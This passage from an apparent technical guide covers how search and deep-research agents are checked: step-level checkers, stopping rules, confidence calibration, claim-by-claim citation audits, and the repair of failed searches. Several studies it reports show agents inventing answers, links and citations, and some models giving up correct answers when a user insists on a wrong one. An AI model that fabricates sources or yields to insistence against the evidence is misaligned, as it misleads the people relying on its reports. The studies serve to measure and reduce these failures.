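2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled each step good or bad and wrote a reason. It could see the right answer, and its instructions made "bad" the default. A search was bad if it was vague, returned irrelevant documents or repeated a failed attempt. Steps after a mistake kept their own labels, because an agent can recover.
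3. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from these examples to write a reason and then a label without seeing the right answer. This model is the checker.

To train the agent, a program explored up to three alternatives for the next step at each point in a search. A branch that ended in an answer was scored on its word overlap with the right answer, and the score was reduced by 10% for each step taken. Roughly, the value of a step was the average score of the branches below it, plus 0.3 if the checker labelled it good. The program collected 15,877 pairs of a better and a worse step from the same point, and training made the agent favour the better one. The finished agent runs without the checker, so this experiment doesn't test rejecting steps during a run.

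The table gives the percentage of exactly matching answers, on average over five test sets and on the one where the agents differed most.

| Agent | Five-set average | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 32.0 | 34.9 |
| ReasonRAG | 32.6 | 39.8 |
| StepSearch | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| PRO-Step without the checker | 32.7 | 41.4 |
| PRO-Step | 34.5 | 44.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the checker helped choose the pairs. Using the checker added 1.8 points. PRO-Step's larger lead over Search-R1 comes mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied 1,000 of PRO-Step's training questions and none of Search-R1's. On HotpotQA, PopQA and MuSiQue, the two agents score within a point of each other.

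Even the 1.8 points are uncertain. When Kim and colleagues raised the checker's weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the average fell to 31.4, below the average with no checker, and at 1.0 it was 33.4. They compared the weights on the same five test sets, so some of the advantage of 0.3 may be luck.

The checker had a clearer effect on the steps. Among runs that ended in a right answer, the share with at least one flawed step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%. QwQ-32B judged these steps by the same rules it had used for the training labels, so the improvement partly measures how well the agent learned to produce steps that QwQ-32B rates well.

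In one example, ReasonRAG searched for the television network NBC when it needed CBS. It repeated the futile search four times and then made up an answer, while the PRO-Step agent changed its approach and found the right date. Counting the new documents each search returned would also have revealed the loop.

Kim and colleagues also tried training the agent on corrected mistakes. For 1,456 questions that the agent had failed, they added the checker's criticism to the prompt and had the original model continue from the last good step. They then added the new steps to the training data and trained the agent again. In training, it got better at telling preferred steps from rejected ones (91% accuracy, up from 81%), but its average test score fell from 34.5 to 23.8. Kim and colleagues think the new steps taught the agent to discuss criticism that it never receives in normal use. A checker that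 gives feedback during a run may avoid this problem, because the agent then does receive criticism.

### Checkers with blind spots

A checker that judges only whether reasoning is coherent can favor reasoning that is convincing but made up. Kim and colleagues sampled up to 128 trajectories per question and had different checkers pick the best one. With a general checker and one built for mathematics, the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew, and were often worse than those chosen by a simple majority vote. More candidates gave these checkers more chances to pick a false but plausible trajectory.

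PRO-Step's checker, which compares claims with the retrieved documents, did not have this problem. Picking the trajectory it scored highest was clearly better than a majority vote on HotpotQA and about equal on the other two datasets. Weighting the votes by its scores helped on all three.

Its labels are still unreliable for some steps. Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 of QwQ-32B's examples and agreed on 91% of answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of pure reasoning steps, which is little better than chance. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Using a different model as the checker may reduce shared mistakes, and a program can check dates, model numbers and repeated queries without a model's judgement.

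### When another search is worth its cost

Another search, like a question to the user, is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the outcome by more than it costs.

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) measured this improvement on 200 HotpotQA questions. Search-R1 could make up to four searches per question. Before the first search and after each one, a model answered the question from the documents found so far, and these answers did not affect the run.

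| Searches allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 34.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 47.0% |

If a right answer scores 1 and each search subtracts 0.02, the third search raises the average score but the fourth does not, so three is the best fixed number of searches. But some questions need fewer searches than others. Search-R1 made 27.3% of its searches when it could already answer correctly, and on ten questions it kept searching after that point and ended with a wrong answer. A perfect stopping rule could have removed a quarter of the searches without losing any of Search-R1's right answers.

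Luo then trained a small model to make this decision and tested it on 800 other questions. It removed only 3.7% of the searches, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Of its 69 early stops, 27 were unsafe, meaning that the model could not yet answer correctly. On the test questions, 62% of its decisions to stop were right, compared with 91% during validation, when it made only 11 such decisions.

### Stopping too early and too late

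Even very capable agents can stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites that steer buyers towards certain products. On its hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages and buying an acceptable product rather than the best one. Smaller search agents have a similar weakness. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

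Prompting may not be enough to keep an agent from stopping too early. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a new prompt changed where a research agent began, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass. An outside program that blocked it from finishing made it continue. One of those longer runs ended with the answer it had started from, so more searching doesn't guarantee a better result.

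Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep searching after a source stops returning anything useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that the researchers could break on purpose. A broken search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The agents called 97% to 100% of these results useless, but most kept searching.

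Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions. Without intervention, it answered only one of them. When the program made it answer after the fifth, it got 114 questions right, presumably largely from memory.

Telling the agents about their budget of eight actions did not solve the problem. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly waited until the last action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models waited until the sixteenth action and were no more accurate. Stating the five-result rule in the prompt worked only partly.

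Enforcing the rule worked better. After five useless results in a row, the program removed every action except answering. Over a mix of working, broken and recovering sources, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of five for sources that recovered after at most three failures, so a real search service would need a different one. Their test also counted unanswered questions as wrong, so guessing from memory could not lower a model's score. In a real system, the program could also let the model abstain, or disable only the broken tool. When Llama-3.1-8B had a working backup search, it switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17% of questions.

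A fixed limit still helps prevent runaway costs. The program should reserve the last call for an answer or an abstention, because an agent can otherwise reach the limit with the answer in its context and never give it.

### Stopping when the evidence is complete

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases the decision to stop on whether the agent has found evidence for every part of the question. A model first lists the claims the answer needs. For the toy question, these could be that Company A recalled a certain toy in March and that a certain laboratory tested it. After each search, a small model compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match. HALT ends the search once every claim has a full match.

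Roh and Han tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, using a 3-billion-parameter agent that could run for up to eight rounds. The table compares HALT with letting the agent decide when to stop and with fixed limits. Each cell shows the average number of rounds and the percentage of correct answers.

| Policy | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 5.52 rounds, 18.2% | 5.71 rounds, 30.6% | 5.52 rounds, 7.6% |
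| Limit of three | 3.00 rounds, 18.4% | 3.00 rounds, 29.4% | 3.00 rounds, 6.6% |
| Limit of five | 5.00 rounds, 18.7% | 5.00 rounds, 30.9% | 5.00 rounds, 7.6% |
| HALT | 4.56 rounds, 18.5% | 4.69 rounds, 30.5% | 5.40 rounds, 7.5% |

HALT saved 17%, 18% and 2% of the rounds with almost no change in accuracy, but a limit of five rounds did about as well. The list of claims seems to be the weak point. The savings rose to 37%, 45% and 20% when Roh and Han took the claims from the test sets' annotations, which a real system doesn't have.

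The method was more useful for an agent that stopped too early. A 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% of the HotpotQA questions it stopped before HALT had found evidence for every claim. Making it continue on those questions until the evidence was complete raised its accuracy on them from 16.2% to 32.3%. Searching to the eight-round limit gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching longer, and HALT mainly helped by identifying which runs needed it. With claims written from the question alone, continuing the flagged runs raised accuracy over all questions by 2.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the test set.

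HALT uses more tokens than it saves, but its checks run quickly, and it cut the average time on 100 HotpotQA questions from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds.

HALT fixes its claims before the search, when nobody knows the toy's name. In the Copper Kite run, the updated notice and Laboratory C's certificate could therefore match both claims, and the search would end with the wrong answer.

### When to abstain

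An agent that stops searching must still decide whether to answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining is worth 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4.

This is positive only when *p* is above 80%, so the agent should abstain below that. At exactly 80%, the agent gets four answers right for each wrong one on average, and the gains and losses cancel. The threshold changes if abstaining also carries a penalty. If each abstention takes up staff time equivalent to a penalty of 0.5, the agent should answer whenever 5*p* − 4 is greater than −0.5, which is when *p* is above 70%.

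The option to abstain also affects whether to keep searching, because a search is worth something only if it could change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer, so it would abstain if it stopped now. One more search has a 60% chance of raising its confidence to 95% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 7.5%. If its confidence rises, answering is worth 0.75, and if it falls, the agent abstains. The search is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 before any penalty for searching.

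More searching can also make an agent less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models abstained more reliably when the search results contained direct evidence against the question's premise. The agents in DeepHalluBench were also bad at declining unanswerable questions.

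### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

The 80% rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Many search agents are far too confident. When models in *BrowseConf* (2025) stated 90–94% confidence in their answers to BrowseComp questions, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. The rule would have allowed all of those answers, but with the payoffs above, each would lose 1.33 on average (0.533 − 4 × 0.467).

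Some models are much better calibrated. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues measured a calibration error of 12.6% for o3 with BM25, even though o3 answered only 49% of the questions correctly. An agent's confidence can therefore be a useful guide to when it is wrong, even if its accuracy is low.

Confidence scores can also help rank answers even when they are poorly calibrated. In *BrowseConf*, accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the average when it was above 95%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents were overconfident, and recommends using their scores only for ranking unless they have been recalibrated.

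To abstain well, an agent needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that rank right answers above wrong ones. An agent that is right 37% of the time and always states 37% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which questions to answer. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and ranking separately for a 7-billion-parameter search agent on eight test sets. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

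| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| Ordinary training, confidence rescaled afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| MSCR | 33.5% | 0.300 | 0.647 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Rescaling gave the lowest calibration error but left the ranking close to chance. The last three methods, which reward the agent during training for stating suitable confidence, improved both calibration and ranking. MSCR lowered accuracy here, but *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also tested it and reports that accuracy remained competitive.

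DualStake adds the agent's stated confidence *c* to its reward if the answer is right and subtracts *c* if it is wrong, with *c* limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is (2*p* − 1)*c*. An agent that maximised it would state at least 0.9 whenever *p* was above one half and at most 0.1 whenever *p* was below. This makes DualStake a poor fit for the 80% rule, because the cutoff would let through answers that were only 51% likely to be right. RLCR penalises the squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is smallest on average when the agent states *p* itself.

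Calibration also depends on when a model is asked for its confidence. Xu and colleagues asked after the last search and again after the answer. In all four models they tested without special training, the earlier estimate had the lower calibration error, though the later one sometimes ranked answers slightly better.

To use the 80% rule, a builder should run the agent on questions like those it will face, group the answers by stated confidence, and find the lowest group that is right at least 80% of the time. The average for all answers above a cutoff can reach 80% even when one group falls short. If 100 answers at 95% confidence are 90% right and 100 at 85% confidence are 70% right, the average is 80%, but answers in the lower group lose an average of 0.5 each. Each group also needs enough answers, since with 50 answers a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage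 points. If no group reaches 80%, the agent should abstain or pass the question to a person.

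## Checking the answer against its sources

An agent usually cites sources when it answers, so a reader can check the answer without repeating the search. Checking a short answer may mean reading one or two pages, but a deep research report can contain dozens of claims, sometimes several in one sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) argues that most of the work in checking such a report is tracing which passage supports which sentence.

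### Checking one claim at a time

A person or a program can check an answer in four steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims. Each should make sense alone and keep its dates, amounts and qualifiers, because "up to 40 injuries" and "40 injuries" need different evidence.
2. Find the passage in the cited source that is most likely to support the claim. It is best to use the copy that the agent retrieved, since the live page may have changed.
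3. Judge whether the passage supports the whole claim. If it supports only part of it, split the claim again.
4. If the cited source does not support the claim, look through everything else the agent retrieved. Then record one of four outcomes.

Suppose a report states that Company A recalled the Pebble Pony in March after 12 injuries, that Laboratory B had tested the toy, and that shops had sold 40,000 of them.

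| Claim | Cited source | What the checker finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A recalled the Pebble Pony in March | Recall notice | The notice gives this date | Supported |
| Laboratory B tested the toy | Recall notice | The notice names no laboratory, but the test certificate does | Supported by another retrieved source |
| The toy caused 12 injuries | Recall notice | Neither the notice nor any other retrieved page gives a number | Unsupported |
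| Shops sold 40,000 of them | Trade magazine | The link returns an error, and the agent saved no copy | Source unavailable |

The second claim needs only a new citation, while the third needs another search or has to be removed. The fourth remains unresolved, because the page may have moved, be behind a paywall or never have existed. If the trajectory shows that the agent never retrieved the page or saw it in its search results, the agent probably made up the link.

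A claim can be true even if its link is bad. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write investment research, one agent correctly reported that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion but cited a page that could not be found. The paper concludes from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, that the page had never existed. That is likely but not certain, since the archive doesn't have a copy of every page.

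*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) defines citation faithfulness as the share of cited claims whose own sources support them, and claim groundedness as the share of all claims that external evidence supports. In the toy report, citation faithfulness is one in four, but claim groundedness is at least two in four.

Checking only the citations can make a report look better than it is. *DiffResearch* (2026) audited ten reports by hand and found that 41 of 76 citations (54%) fully supported the claim next to them, but the retrieved evidence fully supported only 14 of 50 sampled claims (28%). Claims without a citation may explain part of the gap, so the list in step 1 should include them.

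To catch a mistake like the one in the Copper Kite run, the list must also include the claim that connects the answer to the question. In that run, the connecting claim is that Company A recalled the Copper Kite in March, and the original date on the notice contradicts it.

### Why a real link proves little

A working link shows only that the page exists. In another example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent wrote that the UK competition regulator had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. It cited the regulator's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. A program that tests links would accept this citation, and a person might too if they only checked that the page was about the right case.

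*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

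To limit the cost, they used 100 starting questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims from each reply, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field. A program built around GPT-5-mini then searched for each cited source, opened web pages and PDFs, and checked whether the reference was correct and whether it supported the content of the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check. For coding, a whole reply counted as hallucinated if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

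The table gives the hallucination rate averaged over the four fields, followed by the two kinds of failure on research questions.

| Model | Hallucination, all fields | Wrong reference, research | Unsupported content, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

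Search removed most of the wrong references but left much of the unsupported content. With search, 29.6% of Claude's claims on research questions failed at least one test, but only 7.0% had a wrong reference, so about three quarters of its failed claims cited a correct reference. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share was 88%. Someone who checked only that the references were real would have missed all of these failed claims.

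Claude's average rate halved, but the change also varied widely between fields. The rate fell by more than 50 points on research and medical questions but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal ones, and it rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search roughly halved the rate on coding but raised it slightly on legal questions.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues think PDFs explain part of the unsupported content. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so they could not check the details they were citing. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Claude's lower rate of unsupported content may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading more carefully.

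The rates are approximate. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, and the program agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. Fan, Delsad and colleagues also deliberately chose obscure subjects, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since, and a builder can't tell from the paper's figures how those would do.

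Invented links were a more prominent problem a year earlier. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, yet the tools made up links or cited copies on other sites. The companies have since replaced those models, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

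### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim can be true even if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, because the model may have learned it in training. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, therefore checks support and truth separately. A model first checks whether the agent's trajectory supports each claim, including its dates and other qualifiers. If that evidence is missing or conflicting, the model searches for outside evidence about the same period, so that last year's revenue isn't used to refute a claim about this year's. The claim counts as hallucinated only if the trajectory does not support it and outside evidence contradicts it.

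If the benchmark had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because outside evidence confirmed them. That is a good reason not to call unsupported claims false. But they are still a defect in a report, since the reader can't tell which are true without redoing the research.

The checker can also be wrong about what a source supports. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected as contradicting European heart guidelines.

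| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim did contradict the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was right according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the rejections were real hallucinations. Many of the 606 rejections repeated the same claim in different runs. Counting each distinct claim once leaves 160, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations.

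False alarms are common even with a fairly accurate checker, because most claims in a typical report are fine. Suppose a report has 60 cited claims, of which 9 are bad, and a checker judges good and bad claims correctly 88% of the time. It will flag about eight of the bad claims and about six of the 51 good ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove those six good claims, but a person who reads only the 14 flagged claims can find most of the bad ones, so the checker is useful for deciding what to read.

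That person may also make mistakes. *DeepFact*, by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, reports a controlled study in which specialists with PhD-level training judged claims whose correct labels were already known. Without help, they were right only 60.8% of the time. Showing the reviewer the exact passage next to the claim should make the task easier, though it won't help much if the passage takes expert knowledge to interpret.

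Using several models as checkers at least shows which verdicts are uncertain. *YouRA* (2026) used four models to look for hallucinations in papers written by AI agents, and reports both the cases flagged by at least one model and those flagged by all four. Most systems had a high number of cases flagged by at least one model, and the paper does not rank systems on these flags alone.

### Why quality scores miss false claims

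Researchers often grade deep research reports with a rubric, a list of criteria such as coverage, clarity and depth that a model scores one by one. A wrong date doesn't make a report less clear or thorough, so a model that doesn't look up the date may not lower the score. *ReportLogic* (2026) also found that superficial cues could sway ordinary language models when they judged a report's logic.

Builders need to measure both the quality of an agent's reports and their accuracy, because a system can score well on quality while many of its statements are wrong or can't be confirmed. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) scored nine systems on quality and separately checked the statements in their reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second for quality, but only 61% of its statements were right. Its average report had 57 statements, of which about 35 were right, 6 were wrong and 16 could be neither confirmed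 nor refuted. DeepSeek's agent got 76% right, though its reports had only 25 statements on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both measures, coming first for quality with 77% of its statements right.

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduces ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, citation handling, and necessary-fact recall, which is the share of necessary facts that the report includes. Using it, Wu found that strong systems can leave out key evidence and credit claims to the wrong source while their rubric scores stay about the same.

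### Errors that enter during writing

Wu then changed only the last stage of the work, in which a model turns the retrieved evidence into a report. The replacement, ClaimWriter, has three steps:

1. It extracts single facts from the sources and keeps each one linked to where it came from.
2. It makes an outline from the user's request and assigns the facts to its sections.
3. It writes each section from the linked facts.

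Wu tried it in three existing deep research systems. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same.

Both versions used the same search stage, so the better writer must account for the difference, and between 62% and 78% of the hallucination in these systems was therefore avoidable without changing the search. The rise in recall suggests that the original writers also left out facts the agent had already found. A builder whose reports contain unsupported claims should look at the writing stage before paying for more searches.

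But ClaimProbe compares claims with the retrieved evidence, so it can't detect an error in that evidence. A report about the Copper Kite that faithfully followed the wrong notice would score well. The result shows where unsupported claims come from, but not how many wrong answers begin with a bad search. Wu also designed both the audit and the writer around linked claims, which may favour ClaimWriter, so an audit by someone else would be a stronger test.

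Poor retrieval can also cause unsupported claims. The *DiffResearch* audit traced recurring failures to missing figures and to search results that were off topic or contained only a paper's title and other catalogue details. A writer that receives only those details has to leave the claim out or make up the rest.

Some systems restrict the writing agent to what the search has found. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent builds a collection of notes and sources, and a second writes the report from it, one section at a time, without access to the web. This makes claims easier to trace, because they should all come from the collection. But the second agent can't search for missing facts, so the system needs a way to report gaps to the first.

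When a check finds an unsupported claim, deleting it is safer than rewriting it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested repairs on 916 answers, with three models as judges. Deletion alone left the fewest answers with hallucinations. When the program could also replace a claim with a sentence from the source, the share of such answers was 1.4 to 7.5 percentage points higher, depending on the judge. In one case, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

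The size of the improvement from deletion is less certain, since one judge put it at 39 points and another at 4. Deletion can also remove correct information. One claim combined an unsupported date with a supported detail, and deleting the claim removed both. Splitting the claim first would have kept the detail.

Deletion is also too severe for a claim that only slightly overstates its evidence, such as "reduces" where the source has "may reduce". *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) has a model write out how such a claim goes beyond its evidence, then choose one of five levels of repair, ranging from no change, through adding a qualification, to replacing the claim.

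### What a spot check can find

A reader without time to check a whole report can check a random sample. Take the report with 60 cited claims, of which 9 are bad. The chance that ten claims chosen at random include none of the bad ones is

C(51, 10) / C(60, 10) ≈ 0.17,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from *n*. The sample therefore contains at least one bad claim 83% of the time. Reading 16 claims raises this to 95%.

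A spot check is a good way to decide whether a report needs a full check, but a poor way to correct it. If the reader fixes the one bad claim they found and then approves the report, eight others remain. A sample of ten contains 1.5 of the nine bad claims on average, and the reader would have to check 56 of the 60 claims to have an even chance of finding them all.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 14 of a report's 60 claims were bad, a check of ten would miss all of them about one time in 20. Zhan and colleagues found failure rates of 22% to 32% on their deliberately hard questions. At those rates, a 60-claim report would have 13 to 19 bad claims, and a sample of ten would include at least one of them at least 93% of the time.

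These figures assume that the reader recognises every bad claim and chooses which claims to check at random. People tend to start at the top of a report or check what already looks odd, which can miss errors concentrated in a later section. Random sampling is also as likely to pick a minor claim as an important one, so a reader should always check the few claims that the conclusion depends on, then take a random sample of the rest. A program can test every link, since that takes very little effort.

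### Published reports with false citations

Checking even a very small sample of citations would have caught some errors that reached publication. TechRadar reports that GPTZero examined a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only 5 of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Some of the others were entirely made up, and some cited real references with wrong authors or reworded titles.

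GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it benefits from publicity about such cases. TechRadar's article includes no response from KPMG. GPTZero infers from the pattern of mistakes that AI produced the citations, arguing that a person would not consistently reword titles or mistake topics for authors. This inference is plausible, but the mistakes don't show which tool was used or whether it searched the web.

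If GPTZero's count is right, a reviewer who looked up one citation at random would have had an 89% chance of finding a problem, and one who looked up three would have had only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of finding none. Whatever review the report went through probably did not include looking up the citations.

Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026) recounts a 2025 case in which Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee to the Australian government over a report that cited nonexistent sources and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A program can check every quotation in a report by searching the cited source for the quoted words. This catches invented quotations from real documents, which a check that the source exists would miss.

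Observer describes invented sources as the easiest failures to catch. Its example of a harder one is a survey sent to the wrong customers. Every number in the final report can match its source, and the recommendation can still be unsound. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to examine how the survey produced its numbers, not just check that the report matches them.

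## Finding and repairing the fault in a failed search

When a check or a complaint reveals a wrong answer, the system's owner has to decide what to change. A better search index won't help if the agent already had the right page and ignored it.

To answer the toy-recall question, an agent must find the certificate showing that Laboratory B tested the Pebble Pony, open it, use it and return an answer. The agent can fail at any of these stages.

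| Stage | What happened | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | No search returned the certificate | Queries, retriever, index |
| Not opened | The certificate was in the results, but the agent never opened it | Ranking, titles and previews, the agent's choice of pages |
| Not used | The agent read the certificate but still gave another answer | Model, prompt, earlier conversation |
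| No answer | The agent kept searching until it reached its limit and returned nothing | Step limit, context, stopping rule |

These stages are coarser than the error categories of Yu and colleagues, but they correspond to parts that an owner can change.

A trajectory shows how far a run got but not what would have fixed it, because an agent that never opened the certificate might have ignored it even if it had read it. To find the fix, someone has to change one stage at a time and rerun the question.

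### Putting a wrong answer back into the conversation

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used BrowseComp-Plus questions to test whether a model corrects a mistake that is already in the conversation. To do this, they first collected mistakes that the models themselves had made.

1. Four open models answered all 830 questions once, closed-book.
2. For each model, Pagadala and colleagues kept the questions it had answered wrongly. They dropped abstentions and wrong answers that already appeared in the question.
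3. They put the wrong answer back into the conversation in one of three ways: as the model's own hesitant guess, as its own confident answer ("The answer is…"), or as the claim of a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. In a fourth version they left it out.
4. They supplied a set of passages and asked for a final answer, with no search tool.

The study also varied the evidence, giving the model either no passages or one of three types. Neutral passages were on the topic but contained neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one. Partial passages came from documents that supported some of the clues but did not state the answer. Complete passages included the answer. For a given model, question and type of evidence, the passages and their order stayed the same whatever the conversation contained, so apart from chance, only the earlier answer could change the result. The study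 covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model had complete passages.

| Model | Questions | Own confident wrong answer in the conversation | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

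Three of the models almost always corrected their own mistakes once they had the evidence, but Nemotron often did not. Its confident earlier answers lost it 102 correct answers and gained it 18, a net loss with a 95% interval of 12.2 to 19.9 points. An owner therefore has to test whether the model in use repeats its errors.

When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost accuracy in a different way. Of the 67 correct answers it lost, 34 became abstentions and only 19 became the user's wrong answer. The insisting version changed the speaker and the wording and also asked for confirmation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the abstentions may be refusals to confirm a false claim.

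An earlier mistake did more harm when the passages did not contain the answer. With neutral passages and nothing else in the conversation, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When the conversation included its own confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of those questions. A user could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. The simplest precaution when rechecking a question is to run the search in a new context without the earlier answer.

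### Changing what the agent finds and reads

Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool. A search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent could open pages for up to 20 rounds.

On 100 questions, putting the agent's hesitant wrong guess into the conversation raised the share of runs that ended with that guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended with the guess, the search had returned a gold page, but the agent opened it in only three. The search returned no gold page in any of Nemotron's 21. Better search results might have helped Nemotron, but Qwen3.5 mostly needed to open the gold pages its searches had already returned.

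Teams often respond to missing evidence by returning more results per search. When the conversation contained the wrong guess, returning 20 results instead of 5 raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6, and the agents did not open gold pages more often. A useful gain in accuracy is still possible, but a team that measured only recall would have reported an improvement that users might not notice.

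This seems to conflict with a result from Liu and Zhu. On 366 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the rest 2.2%. But an agent that finds a gold document is usually already following the right lead, while an agent that receives 15 extra results may not know that one of them matters.

Pagadala and colleagues controlled the evidence more directly on a smaller set of questions, 25 for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. They used four conditions: leaving the search unchanged, placing a gold page first in the agent's first list of results, giving the agent a neutral passage at the start, and giving it a decisive passage at the start. Each agent attempted every question with and without the wrong guess. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

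| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source, search left alone (without / with wrong guess) | 24% / 32% | 19% / 8% |
| Opened a decisive source, gold page placed first (without / with wrong guess) | 40% / 36% | 38% / 46% |
| Accuracy: gold page placed first, compared with search left alone | +22.0 points (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 points (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Accuracy: decisive passage, compared with neutral passage | +51.0 points (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 points (7.7 to 40.0) |

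Both agents did not open the decisive source in more than half of their runs, even with a gold page at the top of the list. They had to decide what to open from a title and a short preview, which may not have shown why the page mattered. For a system like this, longer previews that include the matching passage could help more than a new ranking method.

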